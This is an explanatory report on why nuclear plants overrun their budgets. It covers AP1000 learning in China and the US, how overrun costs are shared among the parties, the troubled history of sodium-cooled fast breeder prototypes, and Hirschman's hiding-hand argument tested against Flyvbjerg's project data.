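In a comparison of the costs of one standard Westinghouse plant in 1976 and 1987, based on 61 categories in a government database, indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. Indirect costs include engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not the materials, labour and equipment that go into the plant itself. The keepers of the database blamed new safety rules, constant design changes, rework, strict quality checks and low morale, among other things. The cost of the containment building, which surrounds the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only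 part of that. In recent plants, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

Eash-Gates and colleagues do not show that building a reactor repeatedly makes it more expensive, because the later American plants also faced more regulation and higher expectations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Even when the reactor model was the same, different utilities and contractors built the rest of the plant to different plans. The paper cites earlier research by Berthélemy and Rangel, which found that standardisation had lowered costs in the United States and France. Still, the American record shows that a shared reactor model is not enough to make costs fall.

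China's AP1000s are a closer test, because a second series followed the first with a more settled design. The table gives the average number of days from first concrete to each major construction step, based on dates the Idaho team collected.

| Milestone | First series | Second series | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary building module in place | 143 | 74 | 48% |
| Steam generator module in place | 314 | 197 | 37% |
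| Water tank module in place | 684 | 346 | 50% (49% from these figures) |
| Reactor vessel installed | 1,249 | 547 | 56% |
| Top of containment vessel in place | 1,641 | 797 | 51% |

The average reduction was 48%, and the spread between units narrowed by about 60%. The builders now used the CAP1000, a Chinese version of the design with more than 80% local content. They had many committed orders and a national industry that passed lessons between projects. They also had more room to improve, since China's first series had taken nearly as long as Vogtle.

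The 48% covers only the early part of construction. None of the second-series CAP1000s had been finished when the team published in June 2025, so their planned times of under five years were still forecasts. Each milestone's average also includes only the units that have reached it, so the averages for later milestones may be biased towards faster units. Many of the first series' problems, such as those with the pumps, arose late in construction, although the second series should benefit from the solutions. The closest to a finished case is the CAP1400, a larger Chinese reactor based on the AP1000. Its first unit connected to the grid 1,961 days after the first concrete, 39% sooner than the first-series average but about eight months behind its own plan.

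These are also savings in time, and nobody has published final costs for the second series. Two CAP1000s at Lianjiang have a budget of CNY 37.8 billion, a quarter less than Sanmen cost, but Sanmen's original budget was even lower. The evidence that practice makes AP1000s cheaper in China will remain indirect until a pair of these reactors opens and someone publishes the final costs.

Builders in the United States also showed some signs of learning. The Idaho report cites a Department of Energy finding that Vogtle's second new unit cost about 20% less than its first, and that crews completed key tests 38–76% faster. The construction milestone dates do not confirm this, because the two units shared a workforce and delays on one held up the other.

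The team used a model of such savings to project what the next American AP1000s might cost in a moderate scenario. The first row shows the actual result at Vogtle.

| Two-unit plant | Overnight cost per kilowatt | Years to build |
|---|---|---|
| First (Vogtle) | About $11,000 | 10–11 |
| Second | $10,000 | 7 |
| Third | $7,800 | 6 |
| Fourth | $6,200 | 5.5 |

The researchers call these projections academic and not fit for investment decisions. The projections depend on companies building without long gaps and making an effort to pass on what they learn. The first saving is small because the scenario accounts for the gap in construction after Vogtle.

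Nobody has yet tested the projections. The NRC renewed the AP1000's design certification in October 2026 and added lessons learned (POWER Magazine, *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification*, 2026). That month, the developer The Nuclear Company proposed a site in Kentucky for up to six of the reactors (Patel, *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky*, 2026).

France wants to build six reactors of a simplified type, the EPR2. EDF says it will settle the design early, standardise equipment and build in pairs. But in late 2023 reviewers found the design too immature for detailed work to begin, and it did not pass that stage until July 2024. The state auditors advised EDF not to commit until the financing was secure and the detailed design was on track to be ready for the first concrete pour. World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme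 funding, auditor warns* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the auditors still doubted whether EDF could easily fund the programme.

### Who causes an overrun, and who gets paid for it?

If a reactor company puts a wrong dimension on a drawing, the factory stops work until it gets a corrected one, and the installers wait for the part. The owner pays the factory, the installers, the engineers who correct the drawing, and the bank. Forsyth and colleagues tried to measure how far the companies that cause such costs differ from the companies that receive the money.

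They started from the two 1987 cost models described in the first section, one for a well-run American plant and one for a typical plant. The gap between them was $1.31 billion, including interest. They attributed 48% of it to rework, 30% to low productivity, 18% to financing and 4% to late supplies. Then they divided the gap among the parties.

| Party | Share of the overrun it caused |
|---|---|
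| Design and management firms | 40.6% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% |
| Lenders | 0% |

Lenders caused none of the overrun but received 18% of it as interest. Suppliers and subcontractors received a larger share of the overrun than they caused, and the design and management firms received a smaller one. Under a fixed-price contract, this mismatch would cost the subcontractors about $61 million and the suppliers about $22 million, mostly for other people's mistakes, so they would have good reason to sue. A cost-plus contract, which pays actual costs and a percentage for profit, would remove these losses but also the incentive to keep costs down.

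Vogtle's owners and contractors were already disputing who should pay for extra costs before the first reactor concrete was poured. The contractors billed an extra $58 million for excavation, arguing that the owners had given them poor information about the site. The owners paid half, and the contractors sued for the rest. A separate dispute over late regulatory approvals involved $800 million.

Forsyth and colleagues recommend that owners keep a strong in-house team to oversee the work. They cite an older government study of 67 American reactors, which found that plants cost 35% less per unit of capacity when their owners managed construction themselves. But EDF also ran its own project at Flamanville, and Folz criticised it for blurring the roles of owner and builder, so managing construction in-house does not guarantee success.

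The percentages come from a model with many assumed inputs, not from the accounts of any EPR or AP1000. One especially important assumption is that the regulator is responsible for all rework caused by unfinished designs, which is about 17% of the total overrun. That may be reasonable for the 1970s and 1980s, when the NRC kept changing its requirements during construction, but at Flamanville and Vogtle the companies chose to start building before the design was ready. Assigning that rework to the design and management firms instead would raise their share from about 41% to about 58% and reduce the regulator's to about 5%.

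## What went wrong in the sodium-cooled fast breeder prototypes?

The EPR and AP1000 were new versions of a kind of reactor that utilities had run for decades, but the engineers who built the first large sodium-cooled fast breeders had only a few small reactors to learn from. Several of the plants spent more time shut down than running. Many of the faults were minor, such as a cracked weld, a torn membrane or a broken thermometer casing, but repairs to a machine full of liquid sodium can take months or years.

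### How a fast breeder works

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot keep a chain reaction going, and 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Ordinary reactors get most of their energy from uranium-235. But when a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239, which is good fuel. A breeder reactor makes more plutonium this way than it uses up. It could extract up to a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium as an ordinary reactor, according to *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010), a critical history by arms-control experts.

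To breed, a reactor needs more than two new neutrons for each one its fuel absorbs. One causes the next fission, another makes a replacement plutonium nucleus, and some always escape. Plutonium gives the largest surplus when it absorbs fast neutrons, and water slows neutrons down, so a fast breeder can't use water for cooling. Fast neutrons are less likely than slow ones to split a nucleus, so the fuel has to be over 20% fissile, against 4–5% in an ordinary reactor. The core is therefore small for its power, and the coolant has to remove a lot of heat from a small space.

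Liquid sodium carries heat very well and barely slows neutrons. It doesn't boil until 883°C, so the reactor can run at close to atmospheric pressure. A pressurised water reactor needs more than 150 atmospheres, and if a large pipe breaks, its coolant flashes into steam.

Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. It melts at 98°C, so pipes and tanks need heaters to keep it liquid. It is also opaque, so operators have to make repairs without seeing them or drain the sodium first, whereas operators of water-cooled reactors can watch repairs through cameras. Sodium becomes intensely radioactive as it passes through the core, so designers add a second sodium circuit between the reactor and the steam plant. In the steam generators, thin tube walls separate the hot sodium in this second circuit from water and steam at more than 100 atmospheres.

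Losing the coolant stops the chain reaction in a water-cooled reactor, but speeds it up in most sodium-cooled fast reactors. The fuel in a fast reactor is also not packed in its most reactive arrangement, so pushing the rods closer together raises the power and spreading them apart lowers it.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear programme, had tried a sodium-cooled reactor for submarines. In 1956 he called such reactors "susceptible to prolonged shutdown as a result of even minor malfunctions", and the later record mostly supports this. Water-cooled reactors had an average load factor of about 80% when Cochran and colleagues wrote.

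| Reactor | Country | Output (MW) | Years of operation | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1 | US | 66 | 1963–72 | Shut for most of its life |
| Phénix | France | 250 | 1973–2009 | 45% up to 2007 |
| PFR | UK | 250 | 1974–94 | 12% at best in any year before 1984 |
| BN-600 | Russia | 600 | Since 1980 | 73.5% up to 1997 |
| Superphénix | France | 1,200 | 1985–96 | Under 7% |
| Monju | Japan | 280 | 1994–95, 2010 | Never reached full power |

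### Two early core melts

EBR-I, a tiny experimental reactor in Idaho cooled by a mixture of sodium and potassium, produced the first useful electricity from nuclear fission in December 1951. Its power sometimes climbed when it should have levelled off, and in November 1955 operators ran a test with very little coolant flow to find out why. The power rose quickly, and an operator used the slow control rods instead of the fast ones. Nearly half of the core melted, though nobody was hurt. Investigators concluded that the fuel rods had bowed inwards as they heated up, which packed the fuel closer together and raised the power further. Engineers braced the rods in the next core, and it ran stably.

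On 5 October 1966, as operators raised the power at Fermi 1, a larger plant near Detroit, a sheet of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Flowing sodium had torn the sheet from a lining at the bottom of the reactor vessel, which the builders had added late to spread out molten fuel if the core ever melted. The operators needed about a year to find the sheet, because they had to drain the sodium before they could look inside. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed for good two years later.

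### Britain's Prototype Fast Reactor

Britain's Prototype Fast Reactor (PFR), at Dounreay in northern Scotland, started up in March 1974. According to its operators' account in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Unusual occurrences during LMFR operation* (2000), 37 leaks opened in the steam generators between 1974 and 1984, all at the welds joining the tubes to the thick plates that held their ends. The design did not allow the makers to heat-treat the finished welds, so the metal stayed hard and under stress.

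The operators could detect a leak as small as a tenth of a milligram per second from the hydrogen it produced, and they plugged the leaking tubes. But more leaks would start days or weeks later. Steam and sodium react to form caustic soda, which stayed in fine cracks in neighbouring welds and made the cracks grow. Washing the plates with hot sodium removed some of the caustic but could not reach the bottom of the cracks. Finally, workers fitted a metal sleeve across the weld at each end of all 500 tubes in each of the three evaporators. Fitting the 3,000 sleeves took 14 months, and the evaporators did not leak again.

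In February 1987 a different part failed, one of the superheaters that heat the steam further. Sodium seeping through the seams of a baffle shook the tubes, which rubbed against the baffle and wore thin until one cracked. The plant shut down automatically as intended, which stopped the steam that had been cooling the tubes from inside, while the reaction between sodium and steam kept heating them from outside. Another 39 tubes burst in about ten seconds. The damage spread faster than designers had expected, though the pressure in the sodium circuit stayed well within its limits. They had planned for the failure of one tube, and afterwards they planned for 40.

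Other problems had even less to do with the nuclear side. In 1991 up to 17 litres of lubricating oil leaked from a pump into the reactor's sodium and clogged the filters, and the plant closed for 18 months. In the emergency cooling loops, gas collected in the bends of horizontal pipes and blocked the flow. The cold pipes then strained against the hot ones next to them until the welds cracked. New heat exchangers with better-supported pipes, sloped at two degrees, solved the problem.

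Fast neutrons also make steel swell. Researchers first saw this in 1965 in parts from a smaller reactor at Dounreay, two years after engineers had designed PFR without allowing for it. In 1988, operators found two fuel assemblies that had grown by about 40 millimetres. Different batches of the same steel swelled by very different amounts, so measurements on one batch were a poor guide to the next.

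### Phénix

France built Phénix, at Marcoule in the south, in under six years and reportedly close to budget, and it was producing electricity by December 1973. By 1988 its load factor was 60.5%, which is good for a prototype, according to Schneider's *Fast Breeder Reactors in France* (2009). Schneider is a consultant and critic of the industry who advised the French environment minister's office from 1998 to 2002.

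Welds leaked in the heat exchangers between the two sodium circuits because sodium leaving the tubes did not mix properly, which made the outer part of the structure hotter than the inner part and caused it to expand more. In 1982 and 1983, water leaked into the sodium in four incidents that affected all three steam generators. Together, these incidents shut the reactor down for six months and limited it to two-thirds power for nine months.

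Phénix also had unexplained drops in power. On three days in August and September 1989, and again in September 1990, the reactor's power fell by 28–45% within 50 milliseconds, then rose briefly above its starting level before the reactor shut down.

Operators could estimate what had happened in the core from the size of the drop. Nearly all the neutrons in a reactor appear at the instant a nucleus splits, but in plutonium fuel about 0.3% come seconds later, from the decay of the fragments. A reactor is controllable because it depends on these delayed neutrons. Physicists express changes in reactivity as a fraction of the delayed share, in units called dollars. After a sudden change of ρ dollars, the power settles almost at once at

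new power = old power ÷ (1 − ρ)

A fall of 28% therefore implies a change of about −0.4 dollars, and a fall of 45% about −0.8. A change of +0.8 dollars would instead have raised the power to about five times its starting level, unless heating of the fuel had limited the rise. At +1 dollar the chain reaction can sustain itself without the delayed neutrons, and the power can rise uncontrollably in a fraction of a second. The drops themselves were not dangerous, but without knowing the cause nobody could rule out a disturbance in the other direction.

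Investigators found that similar events had occurred in April 1976 and June 1978. Operators at the time blamed a slipped control rod, but a rod in free fall moves only about a centimetre in 50 milliseconds, and it would not have climbed back up to let the power recover.

One theory was that a bubble of argon, the gas that fills the space above the sodium, had been carried through the core. Another was that the core had briefly spread outwards. The fuel assemblies are long steel tubes that stand side by side on a grid and can move a little at the top. If something pushed them apart, more neutrons would escape and the power would fall. As they sprang back, they might pack together slightly more tightly than before, which would explain the brief rise. EBR-I's core had melted because of the same sensitivity to spacing, when its rods bent inwards.

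The research programme took 200 person-years, cost hundreds of millions of francs and produced about 500 documents, but Schneider reports that it never conclusively identified the cause. Shortly before the reactor closed, engineers used a mechanical device to spread some of the assemblies apart and measured the effect. The test could show how much movement a given drop would require, but not what had moved the core in 1989. The investigators also had little evidence, because only six events were known in 17 years, each lasting a fraction of a second, and they could not trigger one.

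Phénix was shut down for most of 1991–94. It then needed a long refurbishment, and Schneider puts upgrades between 1997 and 2003 at about $950 million in 2008 dollars, more than the construction cost of $880 million. The reactor ran at less than two-thirds of its original power from 2003 until 2009.

### Superphénix

Superphénix, at Creys-Malville near Lyon, was nearly five times the size of Phénix. Its construction cost rose by 80%, to 26 billion francs in 1985 prices, including 7.5 billion in financing costs. This overrun was smaller than the 120% average for nuclear power in Flyvbjerg and Gardner's data, but the French atomic energy commission estimated that each kilowatt of capacity cost 2.58 times as much as in a French water-cooled reactor.

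In early 1987 a tank that stored used fuel under sodium began to leak. Control-room staff did not act on the first alarms. The tank was made from a steel whose welds became brittle when hydrogen got into them, and a network of cracks had spread through the wall. Similar steel had cracked in the same way in the tanks of SNR-300, a German breeder. The tank could not be repaired, so the operators stopped storing hot fuel in it. They had to leave used fuel in the reactor until it cooled, which slowed every later refuelling. The investigation also started slowly, because the supplier had laid off more than half its engineers after construction, and the specialist who ran the tank's database had left.

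In 1990 a membrane tore in a small compressor at Superphénix and let air into the argon above the reactor's sodium. The operators ran the reactor outside its permitted limits for three days before they shut it down, by which time at least 300 kilograms of sodium oxides had formed. Phénix, PFR and other plants had instruments to check the argon's purity, but Superphénix did not. That December, heavy snow brought down part of the turbine hall roof. In 1994 argon leaked from a seal on a heat exchanger inside the reactor, and the plant closed for another nine months.

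Opponents had meanwhile gone to court, and in May 1991 France's highest administrative court annulled the licence under which Superphénix had restarted in 1989. A new licence, which required expert reports and a public inquiry, came in July 1994. The court annulled that one too, in February 1997, two months after the reactor had shut for maintenance. In June the new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, whose coalition included the Greens, announced that the plant would close.

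The operator's history of the plant, in the IAEA papers, can be used to divide up the 131 months between the reactor's first and last production of electricity.

| Period | Months | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| January 1986 – May 1987 | 16 | Start-up tests and first operation |
| May 1987 – March 1988 | 10 | Stopped by the tank leak |
| March 1988 – April 1989 | 13 | Waiting for permission to restart |
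| April 1989 – July 1990 | 15 | Operating, mostly at low power |
| July 1990 – March 1991 | 8 | Cleaning the sodium |
| March 1991 – July 1992 | 16 | Extra fire protection, and waiting for permission |
| July 1992 – August 1994 | 25 | Public inquiry and new licence |
| August – December 1994 | 4 | Operating |
| December 1994 – September 1995 | 9 | Stopped by the argon leak |
| September 1995 – December 1996 | 15 | Operating |

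Faulty equipment directly accounts for 27 months, and permissions, inquiries and the extra fire protection for 54. Most of the waiting followed a breakdown, so politics did not necessarily do twice as much harm as engineering. The fire protection also had a technical reason. After a sodium fire in 1986 at a solar power station in Almería, Spain, proved worse than expected, the French regulator wanted the plant to withstand a spray of burning sodium from a broken pipe.

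Engineers from EDF and its supplier counted 101 significant events at the plant and judged that 66 of them could have happened at a water-cooled reactor. They concluded that fast reactors were no harder to operate than water-cooled ones. But their count gives a brief electrical fault the same weight as the tank leak. The leak and the polluted sodium, two of the faults that stopped the plant longest, both arose from its sodium systems.

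Superphénix produced almost half of its lifetime electricity in its last year, when its load factor was roughly a third. Its supporters could reasonably say that it closed just as it was starting to work, although a third is poor for a plant that had first started up 11 years earlier.

### Monju

Japan's prototype, Monju, first produced electricity in August 1995. On 8 December it was running at 43% power when a thermometer in one of the secondary sodium pipes gave an impossible reading and a smoke detector went off.

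The thermometer sat inside a thermowell, a closed metal tube that passes through the pipe wall and keeps the thermometer from touching the sodium. At Monju, the end of the tube was 15 centimetres long and one centimetre thick, and it narrowed abruptly from a thicker base. The tip snapped off, and sodium flowed through the hollow tube into the room, where it burned.

A fluid that flows past a cylinder sheds eddies from its sides. Usually the eddies come off alternately, first on one side and then on the other, and push the cylinder from side to side. If they do so at the cylinder's natural frequency, the rate at which it vibrates when struck, the vibration builds up. Engineers check for this with a ratio called the reduced velocity:

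reduced velocity = flow speed ÷ (natural frequency × diameter)

The sideways vibration becomes strong at a reduced velocity of about 5. Monju's sodium flowed at 5 metres per second at full flow, so a tube one centimetre thick would reach this value if its natural frequency were about 100 vibrations per second. A designer could avoid this by making the tube stiffer. Raising its natural frequency to 250 vibrations per second, for example, would lower the reduced velocity to 2.

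But at reduced velocities between about 1 and 2.5, eddies can come off both sides of a cylinder at the same moment and push it back and forth along the direction of the flow. These swings are much smaller than the sideways ones, but investigators found that they were enough to break the tube. Monju's operator later wrote a more comprehensive design guide than the one then in use from the American engineering society ASME, and gave the new thermowells a tapered shape.

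Small vibrations can break metal if they are repeated enough times, and a tube that vibrates 250 times a second goes through a million cycles in little more than an hour. The investigators used marks on the broken surface and records of past flow rates to work out that cracks had started early in tests at full flow and grown during later running. The remaining metal broke while the pumps were running at 40% flow. A full-scale experiment in water supported this account, so a similar test beforehand could probably have revealed the fault without any sodium.

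The operators made the fire worse. They thought the leak was small and began a normal, gradual shutdown, then stopped the reactor fully after an hour and a half. They did not start draining the pipe until 22:55, more than three hours after the first alarm. About 640 kilograms of sodium escaped. It burned a hole in a ventilation duct and a steel walkway and left a mound three metres across on the floor. The sodium was not radioactive and nobody was injured.

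The state corporation that ran Monju then released an edited video that left out the worst damage, and concealed that its staff had filmed the room earlier. Journalists and local officials soon found out, and a manager who had been investigating the cover-up killed himself. The engineers who described the accident to the IAEA three years later did not mention any of this.

The proposed repairs to Monju were modest and included new thermowells, wider drain pipes, cameras, and nitrogen to smother fires. But the reactor did not restart until May 2010, after lawsuits and safety reviews. In August that year, a three-tonne fuel-handling machine fell into the reactor vessel. Regulators later found that the operator had skipped inspections of thousands of components, and in December 2016 the government decided to scrap the plant.

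### Reactors that ran well

America's second experimental breeder, EBR-II, ran in Idaho from the 1960s until 1994. It produced only 20 megawatts of electricity, but its steam generators, which had double-walled tubes, did not leak in 30 years. In April 1986 its operators disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main pumps at full power. The core heated up and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the power fell by itself without damage. Some researchers suspected that the fuel at Phénix had also spread apart, but at EBR-II this movement made the reactor safer.

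Russia's BN-600, at Beloyarsk in the Urals, is a better comparison for the other prototypes because of its size. It connected to the grid in April 1980 and had an average load factor of 73.5% over its first 17 years, according to its operators. Yet Cochran and colleagues count 27 sodium leaks in that time, 14 of which caused fires. In 1993 about 1,000 kilograms of radioactive sodium leaked from pipework on the reactor side. The next year 650 kilograms escaped from a secondary circuit because workers cut into a pipe before the sodium in it had frozen. Both leaks were at least as large as Monju's, but the plant's staff repaired them quickly.

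The BN-600's designers had split its steam generators into 72 separate heat exchangers and put them in separate bunkers, so operators could close off and repair a leaking one while the rest kept running. In return, the Russians accepted a more expensive design with more places to leak. The steam generators used about five times as much metal per unit of heat as those planned for a later European breeder, and had about 12 times as many welds where tubes met plates, the spot that failed at PFR.

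Cochran and colleagues give a less flattering explanation, that the BN-600 did well only because its operators were willing to keep running it despite the fires. Both explanations are probably true. The separate units made it possible to keep running the reactor, but a Japanese or French regulator might well have refused to allow it after a string of fires.

The Russians also had more practice. Before the BN-600 they had built two experimental reactors and a mid-sized prototype, the BN-350, whose steam generators leaked so much that its load factor was only 10–20% in its first years. The leaks came from tiny cracks left when the manufacturer cold-stamped the ends of the tubes, and they stopped once it machined the ends instead. The IAEA meeting concluded that a country needs to build and test three or four such plants to learn how to do it properly. France doesn't fit this rule neatly, because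 Superphénix was its third sodium-cooled reactor. But the French had jumped from 250 to 1,200 megawatts in one step, chosen a different steel for the fuel tank and left out an instrument that Phénix had.

### Cheap uranium and politics

Engineers developed breeders because they expected uranium to run short. Between 1973 and 1976 its price rose from $6 to $40 a pound, and in 1976 the head of France's atomic energy commission forecast 540 commercial breeders by 2000. By the time Superphénix opened, the price had fallen to about $15. Nuclear power had grown far more slowly than planners expected, and miners had found far more uranium.

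A breeder saves fuel but costs more to build, and fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. Cochran and colleagues calculated in 2010 that uranium at $130 a kilogram added only 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, while building a breeder that cost 25% more than a water-cooled reactor would add about 1.3 cents. By another calculation they cite, which includes the cost of extracting plutonium from used fuel, uranium would have to reach $340 a kilogram before a breeder paid off, even if it cost only 5% more to build.

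On this reasoning, a breeder that never broke down would still have lost money in the 1990s. The IAEA's *Liquid Metal Cooled Reactors* (2007) also attributes the decline of fast reactors since the 1980s "mostly" to economics and politics. Its contributors came largely from national fast-reactor programmes and had reason to play down technical failure, but critics of the technology agree with them about the economics. The British government decided in 1988 to stop funding PFR, after the operators had fixed the worst of its leaks. Germany finished building SNR-300 in the mid-1980s but never ran it, because the state government withheld the final permits.

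Politics probably decided when Superphénix closed, not whether it would. Schneider reports that some of EDF's senior managers had long considered it a costly mistake, and that one of them privately asked for the Green environment minister to be told. Schneider was that minister's adviser, so this is partly a participant's account. Cheap uranium also made the breakdowns harder to tolerate, since a government that badly needed the fuel would have been more patient with the repairs.

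### Fast reactors in late 2026

Russia began work on a larger successor, the BN-800, in the 1980s, stopped after the Chernobyl accident, and resumed in 2006. The reactor entered commercial operation in 2016 and has run on a full core of mixed plutonium and uranium fuel since 2022. China started building a 600-megawatt reactor, the CFR-600, at Xiapu in 2017 and planned to finish it by 2023. Outside analysts saw signs that it started up in 2023, but China has disclosed little about its operation.

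India began building its 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam in 2004. Down To Earth's *One step closer* gives 2010 as the target for the first chain reaction, but the reactor reached it on 6 April 2026, after 22 years instead of six. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026) calls this a historic step but leaves out the delay, as Nuclear News' *India’s PFBR attains criticality at last* (2026) pointed out.

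India had run a small test breeder since 1985, and in 1998 the new reactor's designers gave a paper on lessons from earlier breeders at the IAEA meeting. Officials blamed suppliers, regulatory requirements and late work on a related fuel plant for the delays. In 2025 a minister added "first-of-a-kind technological issues" that had appeared while engineers were testing the systems together. Nuclear News found the delays hard to trace, so it is unclear how much of the 16 years was due to sodium. M. V. Ramana, a physicist and longtime critic of the project, told Down To Earth that the delay was a sign of how complicated such reactors are. In mid-April 2026 the department had not announced when the plant would enter operation. The hardest tests for a sodium-cooled reactor, with hot steam generators at full power, come after the first chain reaction.

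In June 2024, TerraPower broke ground in Kemmerer, Wyoming, on Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled fast reactor that is not a breeder. The company first aimed to open it in 2028, but in December 2022 it announced a delay of at least two years because the only commercial supplier of the reactor's fuel was Russian. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its safety review for a construction permit in December 2025.

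Natrium's sodium will heat molten salt, and the salt will make the steam, so no tube will have sodium on one side and water on the other. This removes the joint that failed at PFR and the BN-350. However, the salt is a nitrate, which also reacts with hot sodium, and engineers have much less experience with leaks between sodium and nitrate salt than with leaks between sodium and water.

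## Does underestimating the difficulty help projects succeed?

If they had known the final bills, EDF would probably have refused to build Flamanville in 2006 and Mississippi Power would probably have refused to build Kemper County. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967) that a bad forecast can be useful, because people start some good projects only when they fail to see how hard the work will be. The essay is a lightly edited version of the first chapter of *Development Projects Observed*, his study of 11 projects financed by the World Bank. Most writers on overruns conclude instead that sponsors need better forecasts.

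If Hirschman was right, more accurate forecasts could stop companies from building useful plants. The danger would be greatest for first-of-a-kind projects, which need the most invention.

### The flowering bamboo

One of the 11 projects was the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which opened in 1953 to make paper from bamboo that grew upriver. In about the mill's seventh year, the bamboo that supplied roughly 85% of its raw material flowered and died, as it does once every 50 to 70 years. People knew that flowering killed the plant, but not that the dead stems would fall apart on the way down the river. New shoots would take several years to reach a usable size.

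The managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. They then collected bamboo from villages across East Pakistan, cut other timber nearby, began research into faster-growing plants, and got permission for a trial plantation of six square miles. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended. The planners had overestimated the bamboo supply, but they had also overlooked the alternatives that made up for the shortfall.

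Hirschman saw the same pattern in an irrigation scheme at San Lorenzo in Peru, which suffered long delays while officials changed their minds about what kind of farming it should support. They ended up using it to test small family farms for landless workers, and its administrators could take the lessons to other parts of the country.

### Two errors that cancel

Hirschman named the idea after Adam Smith's invisible hand, because something seems to hide the difficulties from planners for their own good. The argument runs roughly as follows:

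1. People underestimate their own ability to solve problems, because nobody can count on an invention before it has happened.
2. They therefore refuse projects that plainly need inventive solutions, including some that they could have completed successfully.
3. If they also underestimate the difficulties by about the same amount, the two errors cancel and they go ahead.
4. Once they have committed a lot of money and reputation, they attack the problems instead of giving up, and sometimes solve them.
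5. So hiding the difficulties can lead people to complete good projects that they would otherwise have refused.

Suppose planners expect an irrigation scheme to cost $100 million and produce benefits worth $150 million. The river turns out to hold too little water, and the scheme costs $160 million. But the engineers find groundwater that nobody had looked for, and the benefits come to $170 million. If the planners had known the true cost but not about the groundwater, they would have compared $160 million with $150 million and rejected a scheme that was worth building.

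The argument requires planners to underestimate the difficulties and their own ability to overcome them by about the same amount. This is its weakest step, because nothing makes the two errors match. Planners who underestimate the difficulties by more than they underestimate their ability will start projects that they cannot rescue.

The argument also depends on when the trouble appears. Hirschman compared two British colonial schemes in East Africa that ran into similar financial difficulties in their early years. Officials soon abandoned one, a scheme to grow groundnuts. The other was a hydroelectric station at Owen Falls in Uganda. When local demand for its power did not materialise, its managers built transmission lines to Kenya and to smaller Ugandan towns. Hirschman conceded that the station's survival did not prove it had been worth its cost, because people who have already spent heavily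 may keep putting money into a bad project.

First-of-a-kind plants fit this part of the argument well, because their worst faults tend to appear only at start-up. But faults discovered that late are not always fixed, and the gasifiers at Kemper were abandoned.

Hirschman also described ways promoters hide difficulties, such as "pseudo-imitation", which means presenting a new project as a copy of a successful one. After the Second World War, promoters sold river schemes in Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Iran and India as copies of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American government's network of dams. Pseudo-imitation produces low estimates because it hides what is new about a project. The IT managers' opposite mistake, thinking that ordinary projects are unique, also produces low estimates because it leads them to overlook the record of similar projects.

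In his essay, Hirschman calls self-deception a crutch for people with little experience of solving problems. He warns that it makes serious failures more likely and hopes that planners will drop it as soon as they can. By this reasoning, a company like EDF, which has built dozens of reactors, should hardly need it.

### Flyvbjerg's test

Half a century later, Flyvbjerg tested the idea in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016) on 2,062 projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. He reasoned that if unexpected inventiveness usually rescues projects, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. He used constant prices for costs and took the estimates at the time of the decision to build as the baseline. He measured benefits by use, such as traffic on a road or electricity from a dam, normally in the first year.

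The table gives the averages, along with results from *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015), which uses the same data. The last column covers only the 327 projects with figures for both cost and use.

| Project type | Actual ÷ forecast cost | Actual ÷ forecast use | Share of projects where use beat its forecast by more than cost did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 18% |
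| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 17% |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 | 21% |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 | 28% |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 25% |
| All | 1.39 | 0.90 | 22% |

On average, projects cost more than planned and people used them less than planned. These results differed from Hirschman's prediction by far more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001). Flyvbjerg and Sunstein described a "malevolent hiding hand", in which optimism keeps planners from seeing both the obstacles and their own inability to overcome them. They found that 78% of the projects fit this pattern and 22% fit Hirschman's benevolent version.

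Flyvbjerg also tested whether a few great successes made up for many disappointments, and found that the losses outweighed the gains. Some projects did fit Hirschman's pattern. The Great Belt toll bridge in Denmark went 45% over budget, but its benefits exceeded the forecast by 90%.

Of the 2,062 projects in the main test, 1,276 had data only on cost and 459 only on use, so the test mostly compares the costs of one group with the use of another. This weakens it, but the 327 projects with both figures gave much the same result, with costs 53% above forecast and use 11% below.

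Flyvbjerg also criticised Hirschman's choice of evidence. Hirschman's biographer, Jeremy Adelman, had read the field notes and found that project managers kept describing their own projects as failures. Hirschman admitted privately that he wanted to emphasise unexpected successes, but did not tell readers. Flyvbjerg (2018) writes in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* that the rescued paper mill later became a disastrous failure, as did several of the other successes soon after the book was finished.

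### What the test measures

Flyvbjerg's criterion does not quite match Hirschman's argument. In the irrigation example, the cost went 60% over forecast and the benefits only 13% over, so Flyvbjerg would count the scheme against Hirschman, although planners who knew the true cost would have wrongly rejected it. The criterion can also err the other way. If a scheme with a forecast cost of $100 million and forecast benefits of $300 million ends up costing $120 million and yielding $400 million, it counts in Hirschman's favour, although planners would have approved it even if they had known the true cost. The 22% is therefore not a count of good projects that would have been rejected under an honest forecast.

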